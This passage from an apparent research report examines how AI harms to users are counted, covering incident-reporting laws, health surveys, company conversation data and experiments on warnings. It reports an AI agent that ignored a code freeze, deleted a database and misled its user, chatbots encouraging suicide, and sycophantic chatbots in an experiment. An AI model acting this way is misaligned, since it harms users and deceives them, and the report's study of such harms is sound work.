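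Tesla does not learn of every crash either. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a report on its investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA found that Tesla received data largely from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar safety device. Airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to police. Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers' claims.

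Better data does not fully explain why Tesla reports so many more crashes than its competitors. In 109 crashes where a Tesla hit something in its path, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of them, it was at least five seconds. The agency concluded that Autopilot's design had not kept drivers engaged enough, and that its name might lead them to trust it too much. Tesla filed a recall in December 2023.

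The reports do not provide a crash rate either, because companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. Lambert believes that Tesla's systems cover more miles than any other maker's, so a larger number of crashes alone does not show that its product is more dangerous. NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order, which it describes as an early warning of possible defects rather than a way to compare companies. It also declined to require reports of near misses.

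Much of the detail that would reveal over-reliance stays secret. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the description of the crash, the software version and whether the car was on a road suited to the system. Lambert found that Tesla had withheld the description in 99.9 per cent of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. Reports can also arrive late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla reports that arrived "several months or more" after the crash (Marquette, 2025, *NHTSA investigating why Tesla reported crashes late*).

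Mandatory incident reporting works better for cars than it probably would for chatbots. An airbag deployment alerts the carmaker that something has gone wrong, even if the driver doesn't report it. A chatbot's developer may have the whole conversation but no comparable signal that the user later followed the advice and became ill.

### What the new AI laws count as an incident

Laws in Europe, California and New York now require some AI developers to report incidents. To see whether these laws would bring self-inflicted harm into official records, we can apply them to three kinds of case already described: a user poisoned after taking a chatbot's advice, a user who dies by suicide after a chatbot encourages it, and a business whose database an AI agent erases. For each law, we assume that the harm happens where and when the law applies.

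Sidhu and colleagues compare the legal definitions. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition applies whether or not the injured person was the user. However, the Act's two reporting duties each apply only to certain systems.

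Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems. It was due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Reports under Article 73 should therefore not begin before those dates. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A voluntary code sets out how companies can comply.

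The American laws apply to developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes its definition of an incident from California's SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline for reporting one, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | December 2027 or August 2028 |
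| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

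A poisoning that puts someone in hospital for three weeks would surely count as serious harm to health under the EU definition. But Article 73 probably would not apply, because the Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose, and a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone asks it about diet. Article 55 is more likely to apply, since it depends on the model rather than the use. The company would still have to learn of the poisoning and accept that its model had contributed, and the doctors in the bromide case could not determine whether the chatbot had.

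A suicide could also be reportable under Article 55, because an incident that indirectly leads to a death counts as serious. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the duty to report falls on the model's provider but not on the companies that deploy it. If a small company builds a companion app on another firm's model, it may hold the conversations and hear from the family yet have no duty under Article 55 to report the death, which the model's provider may know nothing about.

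The code tries to help providers learn about such cases. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign it must monitor news, research and incident databases, and give users and others a clear way to report incidents. These steps could reveal some harms that no journalist has covered. But if companies rely mainly on the databases, they could reproduce the databases' gaps.

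The erased database is the least likely of the three to count in Europe. Jason Lemkin got his data back, so his loss was hardly serious harm to property. A permanent loss might qualify, but the definition does not mention data, and a few months of one company's work may not be serious enough. The European Commission (2025) has issued draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covers only Article 73, which applies to high-risk systems, and a coding agent would probably not be one.

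All three cases fall outside SB 53, and therefore outside the RAISE Act. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" has four parts. One covers the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and another covers harm from a catastrophic risk. Neither resembles the three cases. A third covers loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A chatbot that answers a question badly, or encourages a suicidal user, is not obviously out of its developer's control. An agent that ignores a code freeze and deletes a database comes closer, but the deletion injures nobody.

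The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Lemkin's agent gave false information to its user, not its developer. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the RAISE Act would have required the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. One person's poisoning would also have been far below that threshold.

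These thresholds suit laws meant mainly to warn governments of disasters. But the resulting reports will provide almost no information about self-inflicted harm, and the public may not see them. Mengesha and colleagues found that none of the three laws requires the authorities to publish reports, and that European reports will go to different bodies that have no duty to combine them. NHTSA, by contrast, updates its public crash data every month.

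### A law on companion chatbots

Another California law, SB 243, directly addresses harm to users. As enacted in October 2025, it applies to companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs over time. Since January 2026, their operators have had to maintain a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made and what procedures they use to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts.

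The law will produce a count of referrals, which no news-based database could supply, but not a count of harms. If a chatbot fails to detect that a user is suicidal, it will make no referral and the total will be lower. A rise could mean that more users are in distress, more people are using companion chatbots or the chatbots have become better at detecting distress. The law does not require operators to report deaths, so a family's lawsuit may remain the only public record of one. It also does not cover the erased database, or the poisoned user unless the chatbot was a companion and the harm involved suicide or self-harm.

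### Who should report, to whom and with what protection

A broader system would need to accept reports from people other than developers. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) draw lessons from nine American industries, including aviation, pesticides and health care. They describe seven choices in designing a system: what it is for, who reports and who receives the reports, which type of incident to include, whether to include near misses and hazards, whether reporting is compulsory, how far to protect reporters' identities, and what happens after a report is made.

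A reporting system's purpose affects most of the other choices in its design. A system can help an industry learn from mistakes or hold companies responsible for them, but Wei and Heim find that few do both, because people are less willing to report a mistake voluntarily if it might lead to a fine. They suggest that governments may need separate systems. Compulsory reports from companies usually cover deaths and serious injuries, while voluntary reports can cover smaller harms and things that only users know.

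Farmworkers, poison centres, doctors, laboratories and hospitals all contribute to pesticide reporting, and each may hold part of the information. With a similar system for AI harms, the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning could have reported his case months before their article appeared.

Most harmed users probably would not think of telling a government agency. In a longer version of their paper (2025), Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with a product. These consumers reported the problem to the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time, to the manufacturer 26 per cent and to a government agency 10 per cent. Similarly, a user whose files an agent has deleted will most likely complain to the company that offers the agent. But Wei and Heim found that some AI developers have no channel for reporting harm, and that existing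 forms do not always include a question about what harm occurred. SB 53 created a hotline for the public, but the law defines an incident so narrowly that most harmed users have little reason to call.

Protection for people who report incidents matters most when they fear being blamed. American aviation workers can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. An employee who gave an AI agent too much access to a customer database might report the result under similar terms, as long as the employer could not find out who filed the report.

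The aviation model has not always worked elsewhere. NASA also runs a reporting system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that competing AI developers would cooperate as much as airlines do, and general-purpose AI can cause harm in almost any industry. Companies' participation matters less if users can report directly, but investigators would often still need the developer's records to find out what the AI did.

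A low threshold for reporting would bring in more of the undramatic losses that other records miss, including near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. A developer who loses a production database but has a backup from an hour earlier similarly suffers little harm, but reporting the incident could help prevent a worse loss for someone else. However, ordinary product complaints could overwhelm the system. Wei and Heim suggest that systems for users could accept minor incidents, while national systems concentrate on those that are severe or point to a wider risk.

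### Liability and starting with security

Companies are often best placed to explain what went wrong, but a person who sues must show harm, and an internal report that describes the harm and its causes could become evidence against the company. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that fear of being sued is a large part of why companies have not contributed to shared incident records. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor expects plaintiffs to take the same legal approach to AI systems.

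Carmakers also face lawsuits, yet they send NHTSA thousands of reports a year, so liability need not prevent reporting if the legal penalty for not reporting is large enough. But a car may record a crash automatically, whereas someone at an AI company has to decide to investigate a complaint and write up the result. Wei and Heim warn that firms worried about litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, which would leave them with less to report even under a mandate. Legal protection for reports might help. In one survey they cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in court. However, injured users might then lose evidence they need.

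McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. This could make products safer, but the public would not learn how many users had been harmed. He thinks governments should begin with security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing information about software vulnerabilities and companies are less likely to resist. They could add other kinds of harm once they have the staff and experience.

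A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 9333, is more ambitious. The version introduced in June 2026 would define many terms, including accidents, failures, misuse and security incidents, and create a path towards federal incident reporting. McGregor welcomes its voluntary starting points but expects a difficult political fight over its terms and thresholds.

Starting with security incidents may well be the easiest way to get any government reporting system, but it would leave harmed users until last. The tampered coding extension would qualify because an attacker had compromised it. The poisoning, the suicide and the erased database would not, because no attacker interfered with the system in those cases. Official records would then contain more harm caused by attackers but no more self-inflicted harm, which could make reliance on AI look like a shrinking part of the problem.

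Governments could collect some information about these users without waiting for the later stages. McGregor notes that many companies already gather complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without describing anything as a harm. Governments could require large developers to publish how many complaints mentioned an injury, a financial loss or deleted data, without making them admit fault. The figures would include mistaken complaints and omit people who never complained, but they would cover users whose losses were too ordinary to appear in the news, a court case or a medical journal.

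## How many users are affected, from surveys and company data

Surveys can reach people who never complained about an AI system, and AI companies can search conversations that outsiders cannot read. Both sources can measure exposure, meaning how many people, uses or conversations could have involved harm, but they are much less useful for estimating how many of those people were harmed. The published figures also mostly concern health and emotional distress, so they would miss the translator who overpaid her tax and the developer who lost 48,000 files.

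### Health advice and skipped visits

Three polls of American adults give similar estimates of how many consult AI about their health. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a survey by the polling company Gallup and West Health, a group of non-profits concerned with ageing and the cost of care. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) asked about use in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked whether people ever use chatbots for any of eight reasons, such as working out what is causing a symptom.

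| Survey | Dates | Adults | Use AI for health | Effect on seeing a professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese | 27 October to 22 December 2025 | 5,660 | 25% | 14% of recent users skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of AI advice |
| KFF | 24 February to 2 March 2026 | 1,343 | 32% | 42% of those who asked about physical health, and 58% about mental health, did not follow up with a professional |
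| Kikuchi and colleagues | 22 to 28 June 2026 | 3,488 | 34% | 15% of adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor |

The share of users rises from a quarter to a third across the table, but this is poor evidence of growth because the pollsters asked different questions.

Gallup came closest to measuring whether AI had kept people away from a professional. It asked recent users whether, in the past 30 days, AI advice had led them not to see a healthcare provider they "otherwise would have seen", and 2,407 people answered (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Comparing what people did with what they would have done without AI is the right approach, but respondents may not judge the difference accurately.

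Gallup estimates that the 14 per cent who said yes represent about 14 million American adults. But the 25 per cent of adults who said they had used AI for health number just over 66 million, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), and 14 per cent of 66 million is only about 9 million. A total of 14 million would require about 100 million recent users, or 38 per cent of adults.

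The likely explanation is that more people said yes to at least one of Gallup's questions about specific health topics than to its general question. In West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*, 24 per cent of respondents had asked AI about nutrition or exercise in the past 30 days and 23 per cent about physical symptoms, and these need not be the same people. The 2,407 people who answered the question about skipped visits made up 43 per cent of the whole sample. The Associated Press story carried by PBS (2026) applies the 25 per cent to the past 30 days, but Gallup gives no period for it, which makes the figures harder to reconcile.

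West Health also writes that 84 per cent of recent users still saw a provider, but these are probably just the users who answered no. That group would include someone who asked a chatbot how much protein lentils contain and never considered seeing a doctor about it.

KFF's figures look far worse than Gallup's, but they measure something different. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports how many people did not follow up with a professional after consulting AI, whether or not AI was the reason. Many may not have needed to. Nineteen per cent of all adults had used AI to explain a test result or diagnosis, and some of them had presumably just seen a doctor. Others may have been unable to see one. About a fifth of users said the cost of seeing a professional was a major reason they turned to AI, and a similar share said they had no regular provider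 or could not get an appointment. KFF's figure for mental health also comes from only 234 people, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points.

Pew's 15 per cent is an even less accurate measure of skipped doctor's visits, because some people who ask a chatbot whether to see a doctor then see one.

### From a skipped visit to a harm

Skipping a visit harms a patient only if the visit would have helped. If one in 1,000 of Gallup's 14 million people had a condition that became worse because they stayed at home, AI advice would have contributed to 14,000 injuries in about a month. If the share were one in 100,000, there would have been 140. We can't tell from Gallup's survey which share is closer to the truth. Warren Tierney, who put off seeing a doctor about a sore throat that turned out to be cancer, would presumably have answered yes to Gallup's question, and so would someone whose cold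 went away by itself.

Some of the skipped visits probably mattered, since ChatGPT Health often underestimated the urgency of emergencies in the test described earlier. But emergencies are likely a small part of what people ask about.

Surveys that ask users whether AI gave them bad advice can miss people who followed it without recognising that it was bad. In West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information*, 11 per cent said AI had recommended something they thought was unsafe, and another 20 per cent were not sure. The 11 per cent had noticed a problem, which made them less likely to follow the advice. By contrast, the man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide would probably have said, before he went to hospital, that AI had not recommended anything unsafe.

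Among the same people, 22 per cent said AI had helped them catch a health problem earlier, 19 per cent said it had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure, and almost half said it had made them more confident talking to a provider. These claims are no better verified than the reports of unsafe advice, so anyone who counts one should count the other. Mengesha and colleagues similarly say that a full analysis should subtract the harm AI prevents by replacing something worse. KFF found that 68 per cent of adults had searched the internet for health information in the past year, and a bad search result can also keep someone from seeking care.

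Subtracting one Gallup percentage from another would still be wrong, because Gallup asked about skipped visits in the past 30 days but about benefits at any time, and the two can overlap. A person who skips an unnecessary appointment saves time and money but is also counted among the 14 million. Gallup's question about skipped visits also leaves out people a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor.

Satisfaction is also a poor measure of benefit, because a user who believes a wrong answer may be as satisfied as one who got a correct answer. In Pew's survey, 47 per cent of users found the health information they got from chatbots extremely or very helpful, and 5 per cent found it unhelpful. In KFF's survey, 92 per cent of those who had asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied.

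### A Canadian survey that asked about harm

The Canadian Medical Association (CMA) asked more directly about harm. The polling firm Abacus Data surveyed 5,001 Canadians for the association in early November 2025, according to CADE Project's *Canadian doctors warn of health risks linked to AI-generated medical advice*. The news channel CP24 (2026) reported in February that about half used AI search results or chatbots for health information. Those who followed AI's advice were five times more likely to say it had caused an adverse reaction or other harm to their health.

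Later versions changed the meaning of this finding. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (2026) left out that people had reported these effects themselves, and stated that they were five times more likely to "experience harms". In an April interview quoted by CP24 (2026), the CMA's president, Margot Burnell, said that people who follow advice from online sources have a five times greater risk of "reporting self-harm". She was probably referring to the same finding about bad effects from advice, but self-harm usually means deliberate injury, and online sources include far more than AI.

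The fivefold ratio could reflect a large problem or a small one. If 4 per cent of the comparison group reported a bad effect, 20 per cent of those who followed AI's advice did, but if the comparison figure was 0.1 per cent, only 0.5 per cent did. The comparison is also doubtful. People who did not follow AI's advice had little reason to blame it for feeling unwell, while people who were already ill may have been more likely both to seek advice and to get worse. The ratio could therefore be high even if most of the advice was sound.

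The CMA then surveyed 645 doctors between 6 and 13 April 2026. McGill University's *Expert* (2026) reports that 97 per cent had intervened to prevent or treat harm after a patient followed false or misleading health information found online, including advice from AI. A doctor sees many patients, and one case was presumably enough to answer yes. The figure is good evidence that doctors encounter such patients, but it doesn't show how many patients AI has misled.

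### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

AI companies can analyse conversations directly instead of relying on users' memories. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15 per cent show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users fall into more than one of these groups.

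Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied these shares by ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. This gives about 560,000 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning.

The weekly figure of 1.2 million is not enough to calculate how many people are affected in a year, because OpenAI did not say how often the same users reappeared. The yearly total must be between 1.2 million, if the same people had such conversations every week, and about 62 million, if they were different people every week.

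These conversations are also hard to detect accurately. Suppose 1,000 in a million users express suicidal intent, and a detection system finds 900 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. It would flag about 1,900 users, more than half of them wrongly. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and warns that small changes in measurement can greatly affect its numbers. In the announcement, OpenAI gave no error rates for the system that produced the estimates.

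Most importantly, signs of distress don't show that ChatGPT caused it. People were suicidal before chatbots existed, and the 0.15 per cent includes anyone whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a crisis line. The figure for emotional attachment is a closer measure of self-inflicted harm, because it counts users whose attachment to ChatGPT might come at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations.

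OpenAI's later updates said more about its safeguards than about how many users were at risk. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimate of the share in distress. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50 per cent in difficult tests with long conversations about suicide and self-harm. That figure is relative, so readers cannot tell from it how often ChatGPT still responded badly.

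Teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). An average can hide a small group with a serious problem. Time spent also doesn't measure harm, because a teenager might receive dangerous advice in two minutes or harmlessly spend three hours revising for an exam.

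### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether conversations with Claude could distort users' beliefs or choices. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), they used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

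The study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because the researchers could rarely see what users did afterwards. The most common severe form, the potential to seriously distort a user's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user, which may raise the risk but is not a harm that Claude caused. The potential for disempowerment was concentrated in subjects such as relationships and health.

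Some users came to regret relying on Claude. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent personal messages Claude had drafted and later felt the words were not their own. Others had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and acted on them.

These users would be hard to find through complaints. Users who submitted ratings approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment at a higher rate than average. They may like an answer before they discover its effects, or may prefer to let Claude decide.

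The method analysed each conversation separately, so it could miss a slow change over months. Its definition of disempowerment also excludes the loss of a skill unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. A writer who can no longer draft a letter without help might not count, although many people would regard this as a harm.

### An estimate of harmful responses about suicide

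Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate whether chatbots are becoming more dangerous to suicidal users. In their estimate, exposure is the number of conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and harm is the number in which the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage them.

They first searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The two from 2024 were individual suicides. Of the 12 from 2025, only six were individual cases, three reported safety tests that had drawn bad answers from chatbots, and three were general accounts, including one about OpenAI's own statistics. Counting every conversation that the 2025 entries might represent gave a total of between 10,014 and 110,025, almost all from two of the general accounts.

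The entries were clearly unsuitable for estimating the total, so Mengesha and colleagues built one from company and market data:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. They assumed steady growth between these dates.
2. They took 18 per cent of these users to be American. To include other chatbots, they divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75 to 60 per cent. This gave about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
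3. They assumed that 0.15 per cent of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which is about 51,000 conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end. The yearly totals were about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. From OpenAI's test results, they estimated that 60 per cent of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. Multiplying the conversations in each month by these shares gave about 2.4 million undesired responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

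The number of undesired responses therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7, while exposure tripled. Harm per exposure in 2025 was thus 1.7/3, or about 0.56, times its 2024 level. The paper prints the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, but its conclusion that more people were exposed and each conversation was less likely to produce an undesired response is correct.

Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, they gave it a 59 per cent probability. They gave a 10 per cent probability to the opposite pattern, in which harm per exposure was rising along with exposure, and 32 per cent to the data being too weak to tell.

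Individual cases tripled from two to six, about the same as the growth in exposure, but with numbers this small, one more case in 2024 would change the comparison considerably. Database entries rose sixfold, so someone who counted only those might have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous.

The total number of undesired responses was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but the monthly number was well below its peak by the end of 2025. On the paper's assumptions, it fell from roughly 600,000 in July to about 130,000 in December, even though more people were using chatbots by then.

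### Why the gap is not a reporting rate

Comparing the six individual cases with the 4 million undesired responses doesn't show that the database misses almost everything, because an undesired response doesn't necessarily harm anyone. A chatbot might fail to suggest a crisis line to someone who then calls a friend and is no worse off. The individual cases, by contrast, involved suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

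Calculating a reporting rate requires knowing how many of the 4 million responses contributed to an injury. If one in 100,000 did, there would have been 40 injuries, and the database would have captured 15 per cent of them. If one in 1,000 did, there would have been 4,000, and the database would have captured 0.15 per cent. Both injury rates are hypothetical, and the company data don't show which is more realistic.

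Even the figure of 4 million is probably too high. The 60 per cent rate comes from OpenAI's tests, for which the company says it chose difficult examples likely to produce bad responses. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. An addendum to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives the same warning about tests built around cases that the company's existing models handled badly. The failure rate in typical conversations may therefore be far lower.

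The decline in harm per exposure is better supported than the totals, although it also depends on OpenAI's figures. Mengesha and colleagues assumed a rate of 60 per cent throughout 2024, and the fall in 2025 comes entirely from OpenAI's later results. OpenAI separately estimated that its October update had cut undesired responses about suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent in actual use, close to the drop from 20 to 8 per cent that the paper assumes.

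However, the experts OpenAI consulted found a smaller improvement over a longer period, judging that the updated GPT-5 gave 52 per cent fewer undesired answers than the older GPT-4o. If GPT-4o failed 60 per cent of the time, the new failure rate would be about 29 per cent, not 8. Using 29 per cent for the last three months of 2025 would raise that year's total to about 5 million. Harm per exposure would still fall, but only to about 0.7 times its 2024 level.

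The number of users is also uncertain. Raynes and Maese report that about 70 per cent of American adults, or roughly 185 million people, have ever used AI. An estimate of 243 million weekly users must therefore count many people more than once, such as those who use both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Correcting this could lower the estimates of both exposure and harm without changing the rate much, since both are calculated from the same number of users.

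### Whether one company's figures hold for all

Mengesha and colleagues had no comparable data for other companies' chatbots, so they had to assume that those chatbots and their users resembled OpenAI's. Their estimate depended more on this assumption over time because, by their account, ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80 per cent to about 60 per cent across 2024 and 2025.

If other companies' chatbots handled 40 per cent of the relevant conversations from August 2025 and continued to fail 60 per cent of the time, there would have been about 5.4 million undesired responses that year instead of 4 million. Harm per exposure would still have fallen, but only to about three-quarters of its 2024 level, provided that ChatGPT improved as much in ordinary use as in tests.

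Anthropic's data give some reason to doubt that the whole industry improved along with OpenAI. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, in conversations that Claude users submitted as feedback. This does not contradict OpenAI's results, because disempowerment covers much more than bad responses about suicide. People who submit feedback are also not typical users, and the mix of people who do may have changed.

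Companion chatbots may differ even more. Character.AI, the largest character-based service, had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. This growth was slower than the threefold rise in overall exposure, so the service probably had little effect on the trend. Character.AI could still account for a large share of the injuries, because it is popular with teenagers, the group most prominent in the reported suicides.

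A single failure rate for ChatGPT users of every age could be misleading. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that parents' accounts received no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. These tests cannot be used to correct an estimate for 2024 and 2025.

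Google could reduce the guesswork by publishing the same figures for Gemini that OpenAI published for ChatGPT, but as of May 2026 it had not.

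## Experiments on over-reliance, self-blame and silence

Users can report a harm only if they notice it, and experiments suggest that people often accept wrong answers from AI systems, even when the screen shows a warning. Researchers have also tested how outsiders assign blame after an AI system contributes to a harm. There is much less evidence on why users who notice a harm keep quiet about it.

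### Whether people spot bad advice

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) showed 15 short exchanges between a user and a medical chatbot to 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The exchanges were about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. Ten of the chatbot's answers were accurate and five were not. Some sounded confident and others tentative, and seven included a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the advice did not replace a professional opinion. Participants rated each answer and said whether they would follow it or seek a second opinion.

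Accuracy made the most difference to participants' trust, which was about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was inaccurate. Even so, between 11 and 36 per cent of participants agreed that each piece of inaccurate advice was accurate. In the most convincing example, a user with a headache and disturbed vision was told that the cause was probably eye strain or dehydration, and was advised to rest and drink water. Participants were asked about accuracy 15 times, which probably made them more alert to mistakes than they would be at home.

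A tentative tone did little to make people wary. Accurate answers written to sound tentative scored an average of 5.3 out of 7 for how confident they seemed, compared with 5.4 for those written to sound confident.

The disclaimers had no consistent effect either. After reading an answer with a disclaimer that said heartburn was never dangerous and could be ignored, 89 per cent of participants said they would seek a second opinion. But 88 per cent said the same after inaccurate advice about chest pain without a disclaimer, and only 50 per cent did after accurate advice about a rash with one. Participants seem to have reacted mainly to the advice itself.

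This is weak evidence that disclaimers fail, because the survey was not designed to isolate their effect. Only one of the seven answers with a disclaimer was inaccurate, compared with four of the eight without one, so a simple comparison of the two groups would make disclaimers look less useful than they are. The disclaimers' wording varied, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order. Denecke and Gabarron judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without asking a clinician. They describe their work as exploratory. It measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do when ill.

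### Whether warnings change what people do

A larger experiment assigned warnings at random. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied 2,610 people who had been through a personal dispute, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in another person's business. Each participant discussed the dispute with a chatbot in a live, eight-turn conversation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified. Researchers call such flattery and excessive agreement sycophancy. It can harm both the user, who may lose a friend by refusing to apologise, and the friend.

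One group of participants saw no label above the chat. A second group saw a banner that identified the chatbot as AI, and a third saw a longer banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fourth group saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both fuller warnings made people trust the chatbot less, rate it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But the warnings did not reliably make people less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise and make amends.

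Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a chatbot without reducing its influence. But the effects on trust were also small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, so the contrast is less sharp than this suggests. With the fullest warning, people's belief that they were right fell by 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02. The researchers had decided in advance to call a warning ineffective only if the results ruled out a benefit of 0.15 or more. For people's belief that they were right, neither of the fuller warnings met that standard, so the experiment failed to find a benefit but did not rule out a small one.

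Warnings may do more to make people check an answer than to stop them relying on it. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over to see screenshots of a chatbot's answers with or without safety cues. The cues were a row of generic source labels and a short message that the answer might be incomplete and was worth checking. People who saw the cues reported a stronger intention to check the answer than those who didn't (4.72 compared with 4.41 on a seven-point scale). Their intention to rely on it was only slightly lower (4.97 compared with 5.03), and that difference could easily be due to chance.

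More of them also opened an optional panel about sources (42 per cent compared with 27), though chance could explain this difference too. The answers concerned travel, sleep and tiredness and were deliberately cautious, so there was no dangerous mistake to catch. People who intended to rely on them were therefore not necessarily careless.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, because people can do any of these without the others. A user may suspect an answer is wrong but follow it anyway, or check it against a second source that repeats the mistake. All 18 studies listed in the review examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. As a result, when a warning fails, researchers often cannot tell whether users ignored it, doubted the answer but did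 not check it, or checked the answer and missed the error.

General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Describing where a particular system tends to fail was more promising, and helped people find errors in three kinds of task. Citing sources also tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because it made the answers easier to check. But in one experiment, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete.

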